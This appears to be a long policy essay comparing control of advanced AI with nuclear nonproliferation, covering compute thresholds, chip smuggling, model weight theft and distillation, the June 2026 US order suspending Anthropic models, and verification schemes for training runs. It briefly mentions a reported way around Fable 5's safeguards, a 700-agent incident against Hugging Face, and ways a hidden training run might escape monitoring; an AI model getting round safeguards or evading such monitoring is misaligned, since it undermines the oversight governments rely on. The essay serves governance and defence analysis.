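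The table may be too pessimistic. Ho and colleagues reduce each model's abilities to a single number, and a later model that matches an older one on average may be worse at the skill a government fears. Small developers may also miss some of the gains. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, a method makes a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient but a run of 10^20 only 10% more efficient. Someone with 800 chips might therefore have to wait longer than two years.

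But the general direction is fairly clear. CNAS, a Washington research institute, projected that better algorithms and cheaper hardware would together cut the cost of training a model of any given ability about a thousandfold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year. It expected the most advanced models to become more expensive at the same time, so a few rich companies would lead while older abilities spread quickly.

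In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had generally guessed higher. A rule that covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have missed them.

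凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) ("Anthropic says most of this year's Claude models took under 10²⁶ FLOPs to train") reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish concluded from this that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, although it expects the change to affect its own models more than most. If progress continues at sixfold a year, it will offset the tenfold reduction in only about 15 months.

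A lower threshold also covers more models. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028. A fixed threshold can become both too strict and too lax, because rising budgets push ordinary models above it while better methods let dangerous ones stay below it.

In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the disclosure covered "most" Claude models and that the strongest ones might well have used more compute. He guessed that one of these, Fable 5.0, took 3 × 10^26 operations, and that methods discovered since then would reduce this about threefold. Matching it would then still take about 10^26 operations. His numbers are guesses, but his argument is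 sound, because control depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require, and the compute used for an average model is weak evidence of that.

Developers have begun looking for a better measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Measuring loss is more like measuring uranium enrichment than counting centrifuges, so better algorithms would not make it obsolete. However, Kaplan notes that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

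### What export controls have achieved

The United States has run the largest test of chip controls. In October 2022 it restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It has tightened and loosened the rules several times since, and in December 2025 President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a more powerful version of the H100. Checks on those customers have not always been thorough. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department approved sales to a company whose Beijing office appeared to be vacant and whose owners had links to a blacklisted fund.

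Other chips arrived illegally. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of diversion and noted that one of the company's systems weighs nearly two tonnes. But on December 3, 2026, he told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips in them (Caro, 2026, *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*).

The weight of the machines was never much of an obstacle to smugglers, who could send them as ordinary freight. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes four federal cases since 2025 in which smugglers used shell companies and false paperwork to move chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) reports that even institutions on the American blacklist had obtained Nvidia chips.

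Uranium is physically much easier to smuggle than AI chips. The agency's 25 kg would fit in a large water bottle. But bomb-grade uranium is hard to obtain because governments guard it and nobody can buy it on the open market. AI chips are sold commercially, and Caro argues that Nvidia grew by selling them without needing to know where they ended up. *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026) reports that in November 2026, 15 security and AI policy specialists asked the Justice Department to examine whether Nvidia had kept selling to customers after receiving evidence that they were diverting chips. Stricter checks on buyers would make chips a little more like uranium by restricting who can get them.

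EconoTimes' *Nvidia Chip Smuggling Suspicions Spur Call for Tighter US Export Controls* noted that the scale of chip smuggling was still unknown after Huang's testimony. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist had estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The middle estimate would be enough for nearly five of the 29,000-chip clusters in the calculation above, if one buyer could gather all the chips, but the low estimate would not be enough for one.

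Chinese companies can also use chips that never enter China. The Wall Street Journal reported that in March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives. The drives held training data, and the engineers' employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips there.

Electricity companies similarly pay foreign plants to enrich uranium for them. But a data centre's owner may not know what a customer is training, whereas an enrichment plant's operator knows what it is producing. Renting chips still leaves governments more control than smuggling does. As Sastry and colleagues point out, whoever holds the chips can cut the customer off, so a government that learns of a dangerous project can ask the owner to do so, but nobody can cut off someone using smuggled chips this way.

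The controls also gave China a reason to make its own chips. Mills reports that Chinese manufacturers had 41% of the country's market for AI server chips in 2025, while Nvidia's share had fallen from about 95% in 2022 to 55%. Market share doesn't show how good the chips are, and Chinese factories still lack ASML's most advanced machines. Sastry and colleagues mention that other methods might produce high-end chips without these machines, but much less efficiently. Countries denied nuclear technology have reacted the same way. Pakistan spent years building its own centrifuges from stolen designs, and the suppliers' restrictions mainly delayed it.

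For now, the United States has far more computing power than China. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues surveyed about 500 AI supercomputers in 2025 and found around 75% of the total performance in the United States and 15% in China, although their list covered only a fraction of the world's AI chips. Yet the best Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the leading American ones in 2026. Both facts are consistent with a fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, which lets a country with less compute reach that level somewhat later.

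### What still takes a great many chips

Supporters of chip controls reply that a developer who matches last year's model is still behind the leaders. Better methods that let a small developer do more with 800 chips would also let a large one do more with hundreds of thousands. Even Kaplan, who credits algorithms with most of the recent progress, considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

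The leading companies behave as if he is right. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At a rental price of $2.50 an hour per chip, the 10^26-operation run would cost about $170 million, less than half a percent of Anthropic's current annual spending. Most of the rest presumably pays for experiments, other training and running models for customers. A company trying to stay at the frontier is therefore much easier to notice than the size of any one training run would suggest. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

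Running many copies of a model takes a lot of hardware too. A model that uses 100 billion weights for each token needs roughly 2 × 10^11 operations per token, so an agent producing 50 tokens a second needs about 10^13 operations a second. Chips are less efficient when generating text than when training models, so suppose an H100 performs only 4 × 10^13 useful operations a second. One chip can then run four agents, and a million agents need 250,000 chips. A government that wanted to automate much of its research or its armed forces would therefore need far more chips than it could get by smuggling a few crates.

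By the same calculation, the 700 agents that worked together against Hugging Face would need only about 175 chips. Chip controls can therefore limit a state that needs AI on a huge scale much better than they can limit misuse by a criminal group that needs a few hundred agents. They may also help with loss of control, if new dangers appear first in the largest projects. But that depends on governments watching the right data centres. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the leading developers together probably have less than half of the world's AI compute.

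Sastry and colleagues accept that progress in hardware and software will gradually weaken chip controls. They think the controls may affect when people get an ability more than whether they get it, and that those with the most compute should use the delay to build defences. For example, a company might use its best model to find and repair software flaws before weaker groups can exploit them. By the earlier calculation, a group with 800 chips would be about two years behind one with 29,000 at the sixfold rate, and a little over three years behind at the threefold rate. The delay would be much shorter if somebody published or stole the model weights.

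## Copying AI models and the spread of the bomb

Controls on chips and uranium restrict supply. But limited supply alone doesn't explain why only nine states have nuclear weapons, because many more could have built them. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads Longview Philanthropy's programme on nuclear weapons, writes in Asterisk that most governments weighed the advantages and drawbacks of the bomb and decided against it. Whether dangerous AI can be kept equally rare therefore depends partly on whether governments would decide against it too.

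### Why only nine states have the bomb

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. He was drawing on a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, who thought eight more states might acquire the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. McNamara expected many others to follow as costs fell.

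Four of the eight eventually built nuclear weapons: China, Israel, India and South Africa, which later dismantled its six warheads. The other four never did, although they had the industry for it. Forecasters at the time mostly assumed the obstacles were technical. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted making the bomb once it was physically able to. More countries were becoming able to, partly because the United States was sharing civilian nuclear technology abroad.

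Robichaud thinks alliances made the bomb less attractive. The United States promised to defend allies that gave up nuclear ambitions, and the Soviet Union suppressed such ambitions among its own allies. This fits McNamara's list fairly well. Japan, West Germany and Australia had American protection, while India, Israel and South Africa had no comparable guarantee and China had fallen out with the Soviet Union. But Sweden gave up its bomb program without a formal ally, and Britain and France built their bombs as members of NATO.

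Other governments also made it riskier to pursue the bomb. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the United Nations imposed sanctions on Iraq, Iran and North Korea. Robichaud concedes that sanctions have a mixed record against determined governments, but argues that the prospect of them deterred others. Pakistan was one of the determined ones, and it got the bomb. Its leader Zulfikar Ali Bhutto had said his people would "eat grass or leaves" if they had to.

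Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, members without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, they could expect help with civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear-armed members promised to negotiate towards disarmament, with no deadline. The nuclear-armed members also promised not to share weapons technology. The treaty was weak at first, and Robichaud likens it to a white picket fence. France and China stayed out, as did six countries with active or suspected weapons programmes.

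In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device that it called peaceful. The CIA soon listed ten more countries that might follow, but only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea did. Exporting countries responded to the test by tightening their rules, which included a "trigger list" of items they would sell only under international inspection.

Robichaud suspects that a shared norm against acquiring the bomb mattered more than any of this. The treaty now has 191 signatories, and all 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean have joined a regional ban. Such bans let neighbours reassure one another that none is secretly arming. But the norm's effect is hard to isolate, because a country with a strong ally, no dangerous enemy and a fear of sanctions would probably forgo the bomb anyway.

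These restraints also did little to limit countries that already had the bomb. When the Cold War ended, the United States and the Soviet Union had about 57,000 nuclear weapons between them. Even if governments limited advanced AI to a few countries, those countries could still build ever more dangerous systems.

### Whether governments would turn down advanced AI

Most countries that gave up the bomb lost little that their citizens would have noticed. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study military technology, argue in their June 2025 essay for AI Frontiers that AI is different because it is useful almost everywhere. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, whereas a country without AI would miss out on gains in most of its industries, so it would have a strong incentive to evade any ban.

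Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear control system as an export cartel, which works only if its members own something that outsiders cannot get elsewhere. They argue that AI has no such input, since even chips are getting past the controls. Denying AI to a country also encourages it to develop substitutes. If a freely available model is good enough for most businesses, criminals and military planners, fewer of them need the restricted one. They conclude that export controls delay the spread of the technology but cannot stop it.

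One reply is that a government could restrict only the most dangerous models and leave nearly all AI alone. Another of Horowitz and Kahn's points supports this reply, although they use it against the nuclear comparison. They observe that even a crude bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. A country that gives up the bomb loses nearly all of the bomb's military value, but one that gives up only the very best AI models still has the models just below them, so it should lose less by abstaining.

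Rivals may still refuse, because they hope to gain an advantage from the best models. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting lead, though they call the idea unproven. A government that believed in such a lead would think it had a great deal to lose by abstaining, while one that did not might see no need for the restriction.

Restricting a few models also hinders defenders. Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses its Mythos models to find flaws in important software so that people can repair them. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, says the project had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June 2026. Attackers need the same skill, so a rule that keeps it from them also keeps it from defenders unless somebody checks who is asking for access.

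A narrow rule would also need constant updating, because this year's most dangerous model will soon be ordinary. The rule could keep a particular ability rare for months or years, which is roughly what Horowitz and Kahn say export controls can do. Their argument is therefore strong against a permanent system like the nuclear one, but much weaker against a temporary restriction on a few models.

A government might be more willing to forgo training its own AI models if an ally promised it access to theirs. Few countries train the most capable models, and the rest rent or download them. A formal promise of access could resemble a nuclear guarantee, under which a country goes without its own weapons because it trusts an ally's to protect it. But France built its own bomb partly because Charles de Gaulle doubted that the United States would risk its own cities to defend Paris.

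Countries that rely on American AI had reason for similar doubts in June 2026, when the US government barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban covered cyber defenders from partner countries. According to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), the ban gave the rest of the world a reason not to build its future on American AI. It lasted less than three weeks, but a country deciding whether to build its own models has to consider the chance of another.

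A norm against building the most dangerous AI would have to form without the evidence that shaped the nuclear one. Leaders recoiled from nuclear weapons after learning what the bombs had done to people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Robichaud compares AI to nuclear science in the 1930s, when a few scientists could see potential for harm but nobody had seen a nuclear explosion. He hopes for norms of precaution around AI that improves itself, and points out that the heads of the leading companies have voiced concern about safety. Those companies have kept building more capable models.

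### A bomb and a file

A country that has built one nuclear weapon needs more uranium or plutonium to build a second. North Korea first tested a bomb in 2006, and two decades later outside analysts estimated that it had around 50 warheads. By contrast, an AI developer can copy a trained model for almost nothing, without repeating the training.

Nuclear weapon designs have always spread more easily than the weapons themselves. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who ran Pakistan's enrichment programme, sold Libya centrifuge parts and blueprints for a warhead. Libya had no bomb when it gave up its programme in 2003, because it had never produced the enriched uranium it needed. Someone who obtains an AI model's weights, by contrast, has the finished product as well as its design, and needs only suitable chips to run it.

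Theft of model weights is also harder to notice than theft of a warhead, because the company still has the original file after a thief copies it. Recovering the thief's copy would not prove that it was the only one.

The bomb spread slowly even among countries determined to have it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States, Britain seven years after, France 15 and China 19. AI developers catch up much faster. Cody describes a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, devised by the UK AI Security Institute, that would take an expert about 20 hours. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first AI model to complete it, in April 2026. By mid-June OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also completed it, though in only one of ten attempts.

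### How models leave their makers

A developer can publish a model's weights. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and others have done this with powerful models, partly to attract users and encourage outsiders to improve the software. Giving away a model can make good commercial sense, but no government has an interest in letting anyone who asks have a bomb.

Open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that they trailed by about three months on average across a broad set of tests. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate was four to eight months. The gap was still some months in late 2026, and wider if you include the better models that the leading companies had not released.

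The average gap between open-weight and closed models can overstate or understate the gap in a particular skill. An open-weight model may match a closed one at school mathematics but trail badly at breaking into networks, or the reverse. For misuse, the relevant figure is the time between a closed model first having a dangerous skill and anyone being able to download a model that has it, because that is how long defenders have to prepare.

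Weights can also get out against the developer's wishes. In early 2023 Meta gave selected researchers access to a model called LLaMA, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online for anyone to copy. One authorised recipient could do this without breaking into Meta's computers. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND, listed 38 ways an attacker might steal a model, including bribing staff and exploiting software flaws.

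Stealing a trained model is harder than Cody suggests in describing it as a file anyone can send in seconds. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte, and a connection carrying 10 gigabits a second needs more than 13 minutes to move it. If the company limits outgoing traffic from the computers holding the weights to one megabyte a second, the transfer takes more than 11 days, which gives security staff time to notice. The limit doesn't stop an insider from walking out with a disk, so a company also has to control who can reach the hardware.

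A rival can also imitate a model without obtaining its weights, by training its own model on the original's answers to a large number of questions. This method is called distillation. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University trained a small version of LLaMA on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. The project cost less than $600, and the resulting model, Alpaca, answered simple requests much as OpenAI's model did.

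Later that year, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found that such imitations copied a model's confident style far better than its knowledge, and improved mainly on tasks that the copied answers covered. Distillation therefore works best when the imitator already has a capable model and uses the answers to teach it particular skills, such as coding or reasoning.

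Companies now do this on a large scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. These are Anthropic's figures, and they don't show how much the exchanges improved the three companies' models. The apparent speed of Chinese developers may come partly from distillation and partly from their own research.

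Distillation has no close nuclear equivalent. Scientists can learn something about a rival's bomb from its fallout, but they still have to make their own plutonium. An AI company cannot stop rivals from learning from its model while selling access to the public, because the answers rivals want are the same ones that customers pay for. It can make distillation slower and more expensive by looking for suspicious patterns of use and closing accounts.

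### Who decides whether a model spreads

Governments decided whether to build the bomb, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids those that have it from giving it to anyone else. AI developers usually decide for themselves whether to build a model and whether to share it. Gibbons likened the heads of AI companies to a president who can order a nuclear launch alone, and notes that some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree to a launch.

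Publishing a model's weights is more like giving nuclear weapons away than launching one. The company gives up control of how other people use the model, whereas a president who orders a launch uses a weapon that the government has controlled until then. Gibbons quotes two experts who wrote in Foreign Affairs that nuclear weapons offer "no comparable analog" to the public release of a powerful technology that anyone can use and improve. They are right that no government has ever released the bomb to the public, so nuclear history provides little evidence about how such a release would go.

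Gibbons's point about one person deciding alone still holds, and it matters most for open weights. A company cannot recall weights after publishing them, so a second person's consent is most useful before release.

Private companies hold much of the power over AI, which is easy to miss when people talk of a new Manhattan Project. An opinion piece in the South China Morning Post contrasts the Manhattan Project with the Genesis Mission of 2025. The government ran the Manhattan Project and hired firms such as DuPont and Chrysler to help. In AI, the piece argues, the government has become a "mere tenant" of technology that companies own.

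An essay in Lawfare describes the Manhattan Project as a classified military programme with a single purpose, which cost about 0.4% of American output a year, or some $100 billion in today's economy. AI companies spend on a similar scale, but they are making something they can sell to everybody. To keep AI as secret as the bomb, a government would have to stop these companies from selling their main product.

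Gibbons wants the US government to have space and time to deal with the threats from advanced AI. The wartime comparison makes that harder, because a country that believes it is racing for a decisive weapon is unlikely to wait. Even so, the government tried to slow the release of particular models in 2026.

### The American order of June 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump issued an executive order on advanced AI that set up a voluntary framework and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

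Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which essentially involved asking the model to read certain code and fix the flaws. Anthropic said other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted this done under a law with a transparent process.

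Anthropic had an obvious interest in getting its models back, but its point about substitutes was good. Cody argues that the order did little for national security because GPT-5.5 remained available, while American defenders lost one of their best tools. Mythos had been more reliable than GPT-5.5 in the UK institute's test, so the order may have denied attackers some capability. A rule covering every model above a given level of cyber skill would have left attackers fewer alternatives.

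The government eased the restrictions on Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted them for both models on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. Access returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the order an unprecedented use of export law because it treated merely using a model as something the government could license.

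At the government's request, OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 on June 26 to a small group of partners, and it released the model broadly only after officials approved this in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework was therefore voluntary in name only. The think tank accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model, but objects to a president doing so in secret and without a law from Congress.

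The framework was still unpublished in October 2026 (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*), and outsiders did not know which models it covered. Nuclear exporters in the 1970s could read the trigger list and see which sales required inspection. Secret rules can still stop a company from releasing a model, but they are a poor start for an international norm because other governments cannot copy them and developers cannot plan around them.

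The June order also had a technical limit. It worked within hours because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ran on servers Anthropic controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights, the order would have had almost no effect on people who already had them. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce these risks, but only at the right chokepoints. The last chokepoint for the weights themselves is before publication.

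Even then, American law may make it difficult to act. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, says a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. One unsettled question is whether weights count as speech, which the First Amendment protects. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system, whatever the courts decide.

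The government faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when it classed strong encryption as a munition and investigated Phil Zimmermann over the spread of his email encryption program. Cody recounts that by 1996 the government had moved most commercial encryption to looser controls because officials could not contain published mathematics. AI weights are easier to control in one respect. A programmer could write encryption software on an ordinary computer, but very few organisations can train a leading model, so a government knows whom to approach before the weights are published.

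### China's draft export controls

China's government has leverage over the companies that publish the best open-weight models. On October 16, 2026, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of which involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reported that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The American order of June had targeted that kind of use.

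The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or research papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. The exemption is sensible, since no export rule could recall what has already been published. If the licensing applies to new open-weight models, it could let officials stop a dangerous one before publication. It could also become a formality, because free models win Chinese companies users around the world. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim of the draft was to prevent misuse.

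Nuclear export controls became more effective when the main suppliers adopted common rules after India's test. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals, but both took part because neither wanted more nuclear-armed states. Washington and Beijing, however, drew up their 2026 AI measures separately. If one country holds back a dangerous model but a company in the other publishes a similar one, anyone can still download the published model.

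## Inspection, treaties and an atomic agency for AI

If Washington and Beijing agreed to hold back the same models, each would still want to know whether the other was keeping its word. Diplomats call this checking verification. The International Atomic Energy Agency does most of it for nuclear material, and Sam Altman and António Guterres have both proposed a similar agency for AI.

### What the agency does

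The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, helps countries use nuclear technology and checks that they do not divert material to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges members without nuclear weapons to accept its inspections.

A government first declares what nuclear material it has and which sites hold it. For each site, inspectors take the stock at the start of a period, add what arrived, subtract what left and compare the result with what they find at the end.

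The two figures rarely match exactly, because material sticks in pipes and every measurement has some error. A large plant might extract eight tonnes of plutonium a year from spent fuel. If its measurements are off by 1%, its records could be wrong by 80 kg, ten times the 8 kg that the agency treats as enough for a bomb. So inspectors also seal containers, install cameras and wipe surfaces for dust, since a few particles can reveal enrichment that a country hasn't declared.

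Inspection worked in South Africa, which joined the treaty in 1991 and revealed two years later that it had built six bombs and taken them apart. Inspectors compared years of operating records from its enrichment plant with the uranium that remained, and visited the sites of the weapons programme. They found the amounts consistent with what the government had declared. Their work was much easier because the government had kept the records and wanted to be believed.

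Inspections failed to uncover Iraq's secret work on enriching uranium in the 1980s. The agency regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear material while Iraqi scientists did some of that work in other buildings at the same site. In practice inspectors went only to places Iraq had declared, and they learned the extent of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Governments responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access in countries that accept it.

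Detecting a violation does not end it, either. In 1992 the agency's samples showed that North Korea had extracted plutonium more often than it had admitted. North Korea refused a closer inspection, later left the treaty and built nuclear weapons.

### The case for a counterpart, and the objections

An AI agency would let rivals limit themselves without having to trust one another. A government that fears a secret project abroad has a reason to rush its own, and that reason weakens if inspectors find no such project. An agency could also collect incident reports and build expertise that most governments lack. Countries that submitted to inspection might get access to advanced AI in return, much as members of the International Atomic Energy Agency get help with reactors and nuclear medicine.

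One objection to inspection is that software is hard to detect. Inspectors can count chips without learning what the chips are used for, and a finished model fits on a few disks. No agency could therefore keep a promise to find every copy of a dangerous model. The objection is weaker against an agency that checks only how developers use large numbers of chips.

Critics also point out that private companies lead in AI, whereas governments built the first bombs. But private companies own many of the nuclear plants that the agency inspects, and national laws require them to admit inspectors. A bigger difficulty is that inspectors would have to keep up with the technology. A reactor runs for decades with much the same equipment, while AI developers change their methods every few months and can pay experts in those methods far more than an international inspectorate can.

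The most serious objection is that governments disagree about the danger. An atomic agency for AI would be a form of global governance. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supports talks with other countries but says they must not "drift toward global governance".

Fear after Hiroshima did not quickly lead to international control of atomic weapons, though supporters of an AI agency sometimes cite it as evidence that fear will persuade governments to cooperate. In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), the historian Waqar Zaidi and the political scientist Allan Dafoe found that radical schemes for controlling atomic energy won broad support between 1944 and 1951, but that this support could be tenuous and cynical. The first attempt at international control failed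 within 18 months of Hiroshima. By the time the International Atomic Energy Agency opened, 12 years after the bombing, three countries had the bomb. The agency owed its existence largely to an American programme for spreading civilian nuclear technology.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957, but its inspectors gained most of their powers later, through the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty and after they were found to have missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. So a frightening AI incident may not be enough to produce an agency. But the United States and the Soviet Union helped found the IAEA while they were still building up their arsenals, so governments don't have to settle every disagreement first.

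### The Baruch Plan and the leader's advantage

Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented his government's plan to the United Nations in June 1946. It proposed an international authority that would control atomic energy from the uranium mine onwards and punish violators. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The United States would then stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

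The two sides disagreed about the order of these steps. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and put its nuclear work under the authority at the outset, while the United States kept its bombs until the controls were working. Even after that, only the Americans would have known how to build a bomb. Moscow proposed banning and destroying all bombs first and introducing controls later, which would have required the Americans to give up their weapons before they could check on anyone else. In December the United Nations commission endorsed Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and their abstentions were enough to defeat it.

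The country with the best AI model could easily make the same kind of offer by proposing that nobody train a larger one from next year. It would keep its model and the experience of having built it. Even if it were sincere about the danger, as many of the Americans were in 1946, its rivals would see a proposal to freeze them in second place. A cap is easier to accept if it also restricts what the leader does with its existing model, or if the leader gives something up on the first day.

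The Baruch Plan shows how the leading country's offer can look to a rival, but a fairer plan might have failed too. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb and was deeply hostile to foreign inspectors.

### Three inspections or seven

Seventeen years later the two governments came much closer. In early 1963 they were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, but instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some of the doubtful sites. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) recounts that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year, while the United States wanted seven.

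To illustrate what was at stake, suppose instruments pick up 70 unexplained tremors in a year, five of which are secret tests. Inspectors who choose sites at random would have about a 20% chance of finding at least one test in three visits, and about a 42% chance in seven. Inspectors who picked the most suspicious tremors would do better, but no number of visits that Moscow might have accepted would have made cheating impossible.

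Seismologists could not have said which number was right because, as Daley points out, each was a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and each extra visit was also an opportunity to spy. The governments also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the talks on a full ban failed. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the one kind that needed on-site inspectors, and countries went on to carry out more than a thousand of them.

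Negotiators on AI would face the same choice. Engineers can estimate how likely a monitoring system is to catch a secret training run, but they can't say whether an 80% chance is good enough. A government that believes one hidden run could decide the future will want near certainty, while one that mainly wants to avoid surprises can settle for less.

### A ban without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile germ weapons, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

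The United States had already renounced its own germ weapons, so it gave up little by signing the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union also signed, but then expanded its programme under the cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat until it employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments had suspicions, especially after the anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk, but they had no proof of a programme this large until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain.

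The lack of inspections also hurt the side that complied. Ken Alibek, a former Soviet weapons official, wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too until he toured their old facilities in December 1991.

Countries then spent more than six years negotiating an inspection system, which the United States rejected in 2001. American officials argued that inspections would expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories and still miss a determined cheat. AI companies could also object that inspections would expose their secrets, but they would have a weaker case that cheats would escape detection. A germ weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine plant and needs no more electricity, whereas training a leading AI model still takes a building full of rare chips.

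### How a treaty on training runs might work

Daley gives a deliberately demanding example in which the United States and China agree that anyone planning a training run above a certain size must declare it in advance and let it be monitored. An undeclared or unmonitored run of that size would break the treaty. The treaty gives each side warning of what the other is doing but doesn't limit how capable a model may become. Daley considers this weaker than a cap but still useful.

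The governments would begin with an inventory of chips. Manufacturers know how many they have made, and owners would report where each one is. Inspectors could then choose serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. The inventory is equivalent to the declarations countries make to the atomic agency and has the same weakness, since nobody would declare smuggled chips or a secret factory.

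National laws would then require AI companies, cloud providers and the owners of large clusters to keep tamper-evident logs, which nobody can alter without leaving a trace. One way to make them is to have a computer calculate a short code from each entry and include it in the next entry. If someone later changes an entry, its code no longer matches the one recorded in the next entry, and every later code is wrong as well.

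A technical office run jointly by both countries would receive a narrow set of these records and compare them with the inventory. This works much like accounting for plutonium, except that the office would add up the chips' working time. In both cases, a small percentage error matters because the total is so large. If a company with a million H100 chips cannot account for 1% of their time, the missing time equals the working time of 10,000 chips, which could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 290 days.

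A log might also be false from the start. Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard University, proposed a check in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights they were working on. The developer would later hand over an account of how it trained the model, and inspectors would repeat short stretches of the training to see whether the resulting weights matched the fingerprints.

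Inspectors would need to examine only a sample of the chips. If a hidden run used 5% of them, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of those chips about 95% of the time, a much better chance than the test-ban inspectors would have had. But sampling would not catch chips missing from the inventory.

If the records were inconsistent, the office could ask for managed access, a visit on terms that protect unrelated secrets. The hosts might cover some equipment or let inspectors run an agreed test without seeing the code. Both governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and how to respond to one. Otherwise a clear finding might lead to no effective response, as happened with the atomic agency's finding on North Korea.

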